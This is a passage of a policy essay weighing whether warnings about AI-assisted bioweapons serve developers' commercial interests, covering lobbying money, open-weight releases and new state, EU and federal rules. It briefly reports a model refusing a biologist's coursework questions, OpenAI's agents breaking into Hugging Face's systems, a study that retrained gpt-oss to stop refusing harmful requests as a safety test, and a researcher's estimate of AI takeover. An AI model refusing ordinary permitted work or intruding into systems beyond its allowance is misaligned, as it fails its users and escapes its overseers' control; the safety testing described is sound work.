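The theory fits least well on exceptional measures. Biden's order invoked a Korean War-era law, but chiefly to make companies report what they were doing. Most of the strictest controls on biological questions are misuse classifiers, which companies imposed on their own customers without needing anyone's permission. The government's most drastic step, the 2026 directive that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, seems to have been more about hacking than biology.

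Riskification is therefore a better description than threatification. Developers set thresholds, test their models and add safeguards "as a precaution", and politicians argue about audits and reports. This resembles the arrangement that the American advisory board proposed for biologists in 2007, in which the person doing the work is the first to judge its dangers. Kelle and Dando's third case suggests that this could change quickly. If politicians came to believe that an AI model had helped to cause an outbreak, they might impose much harsher rules before anyone had established whether it was true.

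Opponents of regulation make securitizing moves too. When Sacks says that waiting for approval could hand the lead in AI to China, he warns of a danger to the nation and asks his audience to exempt an industry from rules that apply to many others. A senator can't use the theory to decide whether Sacks or Amodei is right, but she can use it to see that both are asking for special treatment based on predictions that neither can prove.

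### Can a model teach what nobody wrote down?

Jefferson and colleagues were writing about DNA, databases and laboratory kits. Their best argument may not apply unchanged to AI, because a chatbot, unlike those tools, can answer questions. Whether computers could pass on practical skill had already come up in 2011, when the staff of the Biological Weapons Convention suggested that online communities were helping to transfer tacit knowledge and that kits were letting less skilled people do work that had once required significant training. Marris and colleagues replied that this might be true of weak tacit knowledge, but that the staff had ignored the stronger forms, which people acquire through trial and error or from a master.

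Collins's three types of tacit knowledge suggest where AI would make a difference first. A model trained on a vast amount of scientific writing might supply much of the weak kind, such as reasons for failure that written procedures omit, because someone has probably mentioned them elsewhere. Somatic skill is harder to pass on. Good coaching can shorten the practice a learner needs but can't replace it, and a model is at a disadvantage as a coach if it sees only what the learner types or photographs. AI's effect on collective knowledge is the most uncertain. A lone user might get from one model some of the expertise that used to require a biologist, an engineer and a chemist, but she would still have to do all the physical work herself, without an experienced colleague to notice her mistakes.

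The 2025 laboratory trial in which models gave novices no meaningful help only partly fits the sociologists' expectations, because bad advice also contributed to the result. Promoters of synthetic biology said that tacit knowledge would soon stop mattering, and they were at least premature. People who say the same about AI may be premature too, but AI is a different tool, built to explain things, so the earlier false alarms are limited evidence about it. A useful trial would follow novices for months and record which of Collins's three types of knowledge they still lacked when they failed.

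## Who gains when the biological risk of AI is played down?

Researchers still disagree about how much a chatbot can teach a novice about making biological weapons, and some of those who say it can teach little have money at stake. Companies that publish their models' weights, and investors in start-ups that build on free models, would do worse if governments decided that such models seriously help people make these weapons. Anyone who checks Anthropic's warnings because of its interests has the same reason to check these groups' reassurances.

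### What a finding of serious uplift would cost

If tests show that a hosted model gives novices serious help with bioweapons, its developer can add safeguards and keep selling it. Users can remove any safeguard from an open-weight model, so its developer's only dependable response is to withhold the weights. One bad test result could therefore lead a regulator or a nervous board to cancel the release, and the company would lose much of what it spent on training.

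This gives such a company more to lose than to gain from testing. A reassuring result attracts few customers, while an alarming one could stop the release or, if the company released the model anyway, help someone sue it. A developer that never runs the test can truthfully say it knows of no serious danger. Critics of Anthropic look for exaggerated results, but self-interest would more often lead open-weight developers to produce no results at all.

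### Meta

Meta gave away its Llama models for years, then turned to closed models after Llama 4 was poorly received in 2025. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, promised to release the weights of the company's most advanced model too. He also published a 14-page essay objecting to the idea that AI is so dangerous that safety requires "an extreme concentration of power", according to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*. Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model* reported his warning that falling behind in AI could become a bigger national security problem than individual risks from the technology.

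This argument suits Meta, which earns nearly all its money from advertising and so can afford to give models away. Free models push down the prices that OpenAI and Anthropic can charge. But Zuckerberg's case, as both outlets reported it, was about power and competition and included no evidence on biology. He also took some positions that could work against him, such as saying that Meta would let its independent directors approve the safety criteria for releasing models, which might delay a release he wanted.

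Meta set aside $65 million for state elections, apparently because it feared a different AI law in every state (The Decoder, *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*). The money went to four super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. By October 2026 Meta had taken back $25 million, and a spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" (Anastasakos, 2026, *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*). The remaining $40 million is less than 0.03% of the $145 billion Meta was prepared to spend on AI infrastructure that year, so the company could easily have spent more on elections if it had thought them worth the money.

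### Leading the Future

The largest network of AI super PACs, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 to support politicians friendly to the industry. Fortune (2025) reported that the network would follow David Sacks's approach to regulation. It wants one set of light national rules that would override state laws.

Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page of the writer Molly White's spending tracker, lists $80.8 million raised by the network's committees. Four people gave $75 million of it, or 93%. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. Brockman has reportedly cancelled a further $25 million gift.

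Andreessen and Horowitz's firm has billions of dollars invested in AI start-ups, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). One is Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models. Strict biological rules could hurt Mistral directly and raise costs for start-ups that use free models. Brockman's interests are harder to place. OpenAI, where he is president, warns about biological misuse and sells hosted models, but it has also released open weights. Brockman helps to pay for a campaign against strict rules, though he says he gives in a personal capacity. His donations make it difficult to divide the industry neatly into companies that play the danger up and companies that play it down.

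The network's biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator and co-author of the state's RAISE Act, which covers biological weapons among other catastrophic risks. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to keep him out of Congress, while Public First, a rival network backed by Anthropic, spent about $15 million to help him. Bores lost his primary in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

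Very little of this spending visibly concerned biology. Leading the Future planned advertisements on subjects such as the economy and immigration, even if that meant not mentioning AI. The network spent about $5 million on the losing Republican in the South Carolina Senate race, and I doubt many voters there heard anything about viruses. The spending shows how much its donors want lighter rules, but not that they paid anyone to say that chatbots are useless to terrorists.

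### Nvidia, Sacks and others

Nvidia sells the chips on which many people run open-weight models. In September 2026 it confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, for nearly $13 billion. It therefore has a growing interest in keeping open-weight models legal. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, complained in 2025 that Amodei thought AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied this. But Nvidia would lose less than Meta from a ban on open release, because many customers would switch to hosted models that also run on Nvidia's chips. Some of that business would go to Google and Amazon, which design their own chips. Nvidia had no political action committee of its own in early 2026.

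Officials can have similar interests. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks held 708 technology investments personally or through his firm, Craft Ventures, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The White House had given him ethics waivers. Sacks called the article a hoax, and his spokeswoman said he had followed the rules, sold some holdings and lost money by serving in government.

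The number of companies is a poor measure of the conflict, because it leaves out how much each stake was worth, and by 2025 almost every software company had some tie to AI. Most of them use models trained by others, so a rule about bioweapons would affect them only indirectly. Still, someone who accuses Anthropic of seeking rules for profit should expect to be asked what he would earn from having fewer. If he had fully disclosed the size of his stakes, people could have judged this better than they could from his denial.

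Think tanks that oppose strict rules also take industry money. ITIF, which argued in 2024 that the alarm over AI and bioweapons had faded, lists large technology companies among its supporters. This funding is a reason to ask which experiments ITIF left out, but it does not change the results of the two it cited, which anyone can read.

Biologists who study dangerous viruses may also prefer the conclusion that AI adds little biological risk. If officials decide that a chatbot is dangerous because it explains certain laboratory methods, they may next ask why scientists publish those methods. A broad rule would also restrict biological design tools, many of which academic groups share. But these researchers' laboratories can also win biodefence grants when the public is frightened.

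### What open-weight developers have tested

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough biological study that a developer has published of its own open-weight model. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers simulated a skilled attacker with a computing budget of more than $1 million. They retrained the model to stop refusing harmful requests and to be as capable as possible in biology, and never released the altered version.

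The altered model scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one in-house test and lower on the others. OpenAI had already rated o3 below its "High" level for biology. Human experts remained much better at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four further tests run with SecureBio, the altered model scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web access. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached "High".

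OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss, chose most of the tests and set the threshold, so it had the same conflict of interest that Anthropic has when it judges Claude. But one flaw in the study worked against OpenAI. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models, so those models looked less dangerous than a determined attacker could make them, and gpt-oss looked like a bigger advance than it was. A company trying to make its release seem harmless would have been better off retraining the rival models too.

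The study's reasoning about marginal risk is harder to accept. Wallace and colleagues argued that gpt-oss added little risk because other open models were already nearly as capable. Suppose five developers release models one after another, each scoring three points higher than the best model available. Each developer can say its model added little, but together they have raised the score by 15 points. Someone has to decide how high the total may go, and none of these developers has a commercial reason to do so.

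OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data and roughly halved several other sets of biology data. Gpt-oss still performed about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. This is evidence that light filtering won't make open release safe, though a developer could filter much more heavily.

Other developers have published less. Wallace and colleagues complained that developers of recent open models had estimated harm by how often the models refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about what a model can do after someone removes the refusals. They cited Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, which was slightly unfair to Meta. Its 2024 report on Llama 3 also described an exercise in which pairs of people planned a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Access to the model made no significant difference to their plans.

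The reports that accompanied DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Alibaba's Qwen3 that May did not include any tests of whether the models could help someone with biological weapons. In February 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said R1 had done worse than any other model in an Anthropic test of whether models would produce rare information about bioweapons, though he did not think it was dangerous yet. Readers may have to rely on a competitor's tests when a developer publishes none of its own.

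They may not get much help from the American government either. In August 2026 the Trump administration told developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to two sources cited in The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*. This spares developers an embarrassing result, but it also denies careful developers the chance to show that their models are safe.

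### Replies from defenders of open models

Supporters of open weights say that wide access helps defenders as well as attackers. For example, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face defended itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restrict cybersecurity work. This argument is weaker for biology, because an engineer can sometimes repair software within hours, whereas a new vaccine takes months to develop, test and manufacture. Giving both sides the same model may therefore help the attacker first. Open models are more clearly useful for ordinary science. The biologist who complained that Claude Fable 5 refused coursework questions could have put them to an open model.

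Outside scrutiny is a stronger reply. Any well-equipped university can repeat OpenAI's experiment on gpt-oss, but nobody outside Anthropic can test Claude without its safeguards unless the company agrees. Anthropic's critics have good reason to value independent testing. But outsiders usually get the weights only when everyone else does, too late for the developer to act on what they find. Giving independent testers the weights a few weeks early would solve most of this problem.

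Defenders can also point out that many sceptics own no AI shares. Jefferson and colleagues were questioning easy assumptions about do-it-yourself bioweapons in 2014, before there was an open-weight AI industry. Their work is harder to explain by financial interest than the sceptical review led by Cohere, an AI company that releases model weights. Even proof that every open-weight developer was biased would not weaken the sociologists' evidence about tacit knowledge.

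The claim that regulation would help China needs more caution. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that countries which drop safety rules to win a race gain little, because AI capabilities spread so fast. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He thinks the claim survives because it gives companies freedom from oversight and politicians a simple story. He rightly attacks its premises before discussing anyone's motives. But he also predicts, with more confidence than the laboratory trials so far justify, that frontier models will guide even modestly resourced groups towards biological weapons.

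### An estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

Soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, an AI safety researcher considered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use weapons of mass destruction. The researcher expected about 100,000 more deaths a year if developers released such models with open weights than if they only hosted them behind good safeguards.

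Most of those expected deaths came from a small chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which the researcher took to have killed about 30 million people. In this estimate, open release would raise the chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". An extra 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths is 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an extra chance of about 0.33%, or some pandemics much worse than Covid. The researcher did stress that a few extreme outcomes account for much of the risk.

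A sceptic who put the extra chance at 0.01% would get 3,000 deaths instead, and no data can show which estimate is right. The answer depends mainly on how many fairly competent people would try to cause a pandemic and whether a widely reported attack would inspire others. The researcher called their own estimate quite uncertain. It assumed that the world would not have much better defences, and the researcher thought strict DNA synthesis screening could remove most of the danger at this level of capability.

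Despite this estimate, the researcher advised safety advocates not to campaign against open models, at least at this level of capability. The researcher was more worried about a roughly 30% chance that AI systems would one day take control from humans. Open weights let researchers outside the companies study and alter advanced models, and let the public see what AI can do. This might reduce the risk of a takeover by enough to outweigh the estimated deaths. For models that could greatly speed up AI research or the development of new weapons, the researcher thought open release would probably do more harm than good.

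One reader objected that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models, which would make the benefit smaller. Safety researchers also benefit professionally from free access to good models, so this conclusion deserves the same scrutiny as Zuckerberg's. But someone who only wanted to promote open weights would be unlikely to begin by saying that open weights might kill 100,000 people a year.

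### Money and disclosure on the two sides

The clearest financial comparison is between the two election networks, though neither exists mainly to argue about biology. Citation Needed's *Public First* gives the figures for the network that Anthropic supports, and its page on Leading the Future gives those for the opposing network. Each network claims to have raised more than its super PACs report, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

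| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total it claims to have raised | More than $140 million by April 2026 | More than $80 million by June 2026 |
| Raised by its super PACs, according to Citation Needed | $80.8 million | $12.9 million |
| Spent on congressional races, according to Citation Needed | $37.3 million | $23.3 million |
| Affiliate that need not name its donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |

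Anthropic provided half of Public First Action's $80 million, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the money on the condition that it not be spent on elections. That condition has limited effect, because the group can use Anthropic's money for staff and issue campaigns and spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own to the super PACs, and several of his employees gave large sums.

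The safety side has disclosed less about its donors than Leading the Future has. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculated that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to its super PACs, while Leading the Future named its funders. The criticism is fair, because Public First Action lists transparency as its top policy issue for AI companies. Leading the Future has been less open about where its money goes. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an Intercept investigation, reports that the super PAC sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

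Outside elections, frontier developers and philanthropists such as Moskovitz and Tuna have paid for much of the testing and policy research on AI and bioweapons, while open-weight developers have paid for little. A senator may therefore hear more from the industry's donors than from worried experts during a campaign, and the reverse at a hearing.

These opposing interests do not cancel out. If one side described the danger as ten times its true size and the other as half, a senator who averaged the two would still overestimate it more than fivefold. The two sides also share some interests. Meta and Anthropic both want investors to believe that AI will transform science, so neither has much reason to say that its models are bad at biology.

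Independent testers could repeat OpenAI's retraining experiment on the leading open models without any company's permission, since the weights are public. OpenAI assumed a computing budget of $1 million to $10 million. The two networks spent $21.3 million on Bores's primary alone, enough for at least two such experiments.

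## Have the rules adopted so far favoured the companies that gave the warnings?

Frontier developers' motives are hard to observe, but the rules that governments have made since 2023 are public. If the developers had used fear of bioweapons to gain an advantage over competitors, those rules should include measures they asked for, burden their rivals more heavily, and restrict open-weight models, their cheapest competition. A sincere campaign against bioweapons would also produce measures that its leaders had asked for, and it might well restrict open weights. Who bears the heavier burden is therefore a better guide to capture than the other two signs.

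| Measure | Who asked for it | Who resisted it | Whom it binds | Open-weight models | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, signed September 29, 2025 | State senator Scott Wiener, with Anthropic's support | Trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress | Developers of the largest models, and mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Allowed, with the same duties as other models | In force since January 2026 |
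| New York's RAISE Act, signed December 19, 2025, and amended March 27, 2026 | State legislators including Alex Bores, with Anthropic's support | Much of the technology industry | Almost the same companies as in California | Allowed, with the same duties as other models | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | EU institutions | France, Germany and Italy for a time; Meta refused to sign the code of practice | Developers that supply the EU, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Excused some paperwork unless the model poses "systemic risk" | The European Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 |
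| Executive Order 14409, June 2, 2026 | White House officials | David Sacks, until the review period became shorter | Nobody | Reportedly left out | Testing framework finished but unpublished |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 29, 2026 | President Trump and six companies | Microsoft's and Amazon's leaders attended but did not sign | Nobody, legally | No separate rule | Signed, with no means of enforcement |

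### Size thresholds in California and New York

Under California's law, a company is a "frontier developer" if it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, and a "large" one if it and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million the year before (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, assess their models for catastrophic risks and regularly report to the state on the risks of using those models internally. Catastrophic risks include expert-level help with a biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

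Companies with revenue below $500 million are only partly exempt. They must still publish a short description of any model of that size they have trained, and report serious incidents. A company that has never trained one has no duties under the law, which exempts nearly every start-up, because most of them build on other companies' models. Biological design tools are mostly exempt too, since the law covers only models with broad training data and general uses. The revenue test also lightens the duties of laboratories that have raised billions from investors but sell little, and these are among the most likely future rivals of Anthropic and OpenAI. It does not lighten them for a small laboratory owned by a giant company.

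Among large developers, the law required the least of those that already published safety frameworks, such as Anthropic. They can also meet its reporting requirement with the system cards they already issue. This slightly supports the charge of capture, because a large competitor without a framework had to write one, though a company with $500 million in revenue can afford to do so.

The law that Anthropic supported prohibits a developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Legislators were probably thinking of companies that hide dangers, but the wording applies equally to a company that knowingly overstates how much its model could help a terrorist, which is the worst thing Anthropic's critics accuse it of.

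New York's legislature first passed a tougher version of the RAISE Act. It counted developers as large if they had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), so it would have covered a rich start-up with no revenue. It also prohibited releasing a frontier model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" (DLA Piper, 2025), which could have stopped some open-weight releases.

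Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with legislators to remove the prohibition. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that the amended law uses California's revenue test and has lower penalties than the original. Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. California's bill had also become milder. An earlier draft would have required outside audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee, but the final law only requires large developers to disclose how far outsiders were involved in their assessments.

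The remaining duties are similar in the two states, though New York requires companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours and California allows 15 days. New York's fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Even the $3 million fine would be only 0.6% of annual revenue for a company just above the threshold. That is still a larger share than for Anthropic, which would pay less than 0.005% at its August 2026 revenue rate of $65 billion a year.

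New York has at least tried to avoid depending on the companies for expertise. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), in November it opened a centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, to test advanced models independently and help the state review developers' safety frameworks.

### Europe's lower threshold

The European Union's rules look more like a regulatory moat. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its dangers and report serious incidents. The code of practice that accompanies the Act lists CBRN weapons among those dangers. The Act has no exemption for low revenue, so these extra duties probably apply to Mistral,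 the French open-weight developer. Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork for ordinary models, but not for models with systemic risk.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers, order them to withdraw a model, and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $65 billion in revenue could be fined nearly $2 billion, about 650 times the maximum fine in New York. A withdrawal order is harder on open-weight developers because they can't recall copies.

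But the American companies that warned about bioweapons did not get these rules by asking for them. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and European legislators and governments added the duties for general-purpose models during negotiations. TIME reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google later signed the code of practice, which may mean only that they found it tolerable. So of the five measures in the table, the companies accused of capture did the least to bring about the one that is hardest on small and open-weight developers.

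### The ban that did not come

In an online debate about AI and bioweapons in November 2023, one commenter thought it "quite possible" that within two years governments would ban open models more capable than GPT-4 because of the biological risk. The commenter cited Biden's executive order, which had asked for a report on open models and required companies to tell the government how they protected their weights. One would expect these steps from officials who were considering a ban.

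The United States had not banned open models by November 2025. The Commerce Department's report, delivered in July 2024, recommended monitoring them for danger but not restricting them yet. A year later the Trump administration's AI Action Plan emphasised their importance, as the law firm O'Melveny noted, and OpenAI released its gpt-oss open models the following month. "Quite possible" is a cautious phrase that could mean a 40% chance, so the lack of a ban does not discredit that prediction. It is harder to reconcile with the view that a ban was the obvious purpose of the warnings.

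The weakness of open models does not explain why officials held back. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. If the gap was similar in 2025, an open model would have matched Claude Opus 4, the first model for which Anthropic introduced its stricter biological protections, by about September 2025. Epoch's estimate is of general ability, and open models may lag further behind in biology. Even so, the kind of model that was supposed to provoke a ban had probably arrived before the commenter's two years ended.

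Another participant in the debate expected the rules to tighten over time because regulators are cautious and seldom give up powers. So far American rules have mostly loosened. Trump revoked Biden's order and New York narrowed its law, while the threshold of 10^26 operations has stayed where Biden set it. But a fixed threshold covers more models as developers train larger ones. No known model had passed it in 2023, and several have since. California's technology department must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to change the definitions. The legislature also stated in the law that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

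Chinese open-weight models have become popular with American companies. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a congressional report on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many different models. The report found that in August, 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token. OpenRouter's customers like to choose among models, so the share across the whole economy may be lower, but the figure also leaves out companies that run open models on their own computers. Anyone who warned about bioweapons to keep cheap open models out of the American market has had little success.

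Congress has acted mainly out of concern about China. In September it advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Another bill would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices. Because it restricts models by country of origin, it would benefit American open-weight developers such as Meta as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work on open weights, but only at certain chokepoints.

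### Who wrote the federal rules?

The federal government has been more interested in stopping binding rules than in writing them. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), Trump signed an order in late 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The order put the White House at odds with two state laws that Anthropic had supported.

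Industry then helped to weaken the administration's own plans. In May 2026 mattsbiodefense described reports that Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, had floated an approval process like the one for new medicines and met fierce opposition from the industry. The plan was reduced to a voluntary scheme in which companies would share models with the government 90 days before release, and Trump cancelled the signing of that at the last moment. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says that Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, reportedly helped persuade Trump to cancel, and dropped his opposition after the review period was cut to 30 days. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

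The order that Trump signed in June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, dealt with hacking rather than biology. It states that nothing in the relevant section authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. It gave them no legal advantage over anyone, and a company that had spent three years warning about biology in order to get a licensing system would not have got one from it.

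The testing framework that followed gives critics more evidence. Officials went through it with leading companies at the White House in August and decided not to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, cited a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed it. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that various smaller companies also attended that day, so the large companies' access may have been less exclusive than the source suggested. A company that missed the briefing would still have to decide whether to volunteer for the process without being able to read its terms.

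Leaving open-weight models out of the framework spares their developers a review, but it could also cost them business. Nolan found that some smaller laboratories feared customers would come to prefer closed models that the government had in effect approved. Their fear is reasonable, because a bank choosing a model might treat a government test as a guarantee. The effect will depend partly on whether companies may advertise that they took part, which outsiders can't find out, as with the rest of the framework.

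Of the rules adopted so far, the September accord gives the large companies the clearest role in drafting. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside evaluator and oversight by a board committee. The controls should cover biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical threats. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that no government-appointed auditor will check the results and that the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves".

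Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that the accord also says these standards could later become law. Companies that did not help write them might then have to follow them. This is a plausible route to regulatory capture, but the six signatories would find it hard to agree on rules against open weights, which Meta and Nvidia want to keep legal.

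The government has not treated Anthropic like a company that controls its regulators. In February 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms against using Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of power. When the Commerce Department's restrictions kept Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market for 18 days, OpenAI kept selling its own models, so OpenAI probably gained more from the government's alarm in the short run than Anthropic did.

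### Anthropic's own promise

Anthropic also changed a rule that applied only to itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed it to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The version that took effect on February 24, 2026 dropped that commitment, so Anthropic would no longer pause development over inadequate safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

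Critics can fairly call this convenient, because the company kept warning the public about dangerous models while giving itself more freedom to build them. Relaxing one of its most important restrictions as competition grew undermines the idea that its restrictions prove its sincerity.

Anthropic's new wording fits the charge of regulatory capture less well. If Anthropic had obtained rules that held back its rivals, it would have had less reason to fear that they would overtake it during a pause. The wording suggests that Anthropic expected no such protection. In practice the company has not given up delays altogether, since it held back the training of its next model for at least six weeks in late 2026.

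The episode also shows how little the state laws restrain a company that wants to change its commitments. A large developer in California must follow its published framework, but it can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A competitor that finds the law burdensome can therefore adopt an easier framework, so the law gives established companies little protection from competition and is a fairly weak safeguard.

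### Why a failed attempt would look much the same

None of the five measures does much to protect Anthropic or OpenAI from competitors, and the one that comes closest, a European measure, was not their idea. This counts against the claim that warnings about bioweapons have already led to regulatory capture. It is much weaker evidence that nobody tried, because an attempt can fail. Sacks and the donors behind Leading the Future used money and access to the president to oppose strict rules, and they mostly won in Washington.

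Suppose a senator thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is attempting regulatory capture. She guesses that an attempt would have had a 20% chance of producing protective rules by now, and that such rules would have had a 5% chance of appearing without one. Their absence is then 80% likely if there was an attempt and 95% likely if there wasn't, so she should lower her estimate from 50% to about 46%. She would have to lower it much further if she thought an attempt was almost certain to succeed, but few lobbyists can be that sure of getting what they want from Congress.

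Some of the rules that could help the leading companies most are still in draft. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In the House, the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*). Democrats won both houses in November, and Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

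MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that a bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would have the National Security Agency review whether powerful models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons before they are released. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing a model. If the agency recommended monitoring users, an open-weight developer could not comply. The bill allows a release if the government misses its deadline of 30 days, or 60 with an extension, so a newcomer would not have to wait indefinitely.

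The leading laboratories also want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate on security threats, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. The think tank proposes granting this protection only to laboratories that promise to regularly release capable open-weight models that have passed independent risk tests. A laboratory that wanted protection only to stop attacks and theft might accept that condition, although it would have to help its cheapest competitors. If Congress granted the protection without that condition and the laboratories used it to agree on which models to withhold, they would gain a bigger advantage over their rivals than from anything in the table.

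## When does a suspect motive give reason to doubt a claim?

Defenders of the warnings rely most on the argument that a speaker's motive has no bearing on whether a claim is true. Even if a leaked memo proved that Anthropic had warned about bioweapons to hurt its competitors, it would not show whether Claude can help a novice make a weapon. This argument is sound when the public can examine the evidence, but much weaker when the public has only the speaker's word, as it often does with bioweapons.

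### Arguments and testimony

Philosophers call judging a belief only by its origin the "genetic fallacy." Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, connects it with a distinction philosophers have widely accepted since at least 1938, between how someone came to hold a belief and what justifies it. If a chemist gets an idea from a dream, her experiments support it just as well as if she had found it in a textbook.

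In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement (2002) imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that voters would otherwise reject her. It would be a fallacy to conclude from this that her position is wrong. If the position had instead cost her campaign donations, people might admire her courage, but it would still be a fallacy to conclude that she was right.

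People commit a closely related fallacy, the circumstantial ad hominem, when they dismiss a view because the speaker benefits from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fallacies* gives the example of industrialists who produce studies showing that pollution from their factories is within the law. Readers may reject the studies as self-serving, but the studies could be sound.

Lander University's *Ad Hominem and Related Fallacies* treats it as fair to challenge an eyewitness to a crime on the ground that she sees badly. She offers the jury no argument to examine and asks them to rely on her eyesight, so how well she sees is part of the evidence. A company that announces the result of an unpublished test similarly asks the public to rely on its honesty and judgment.

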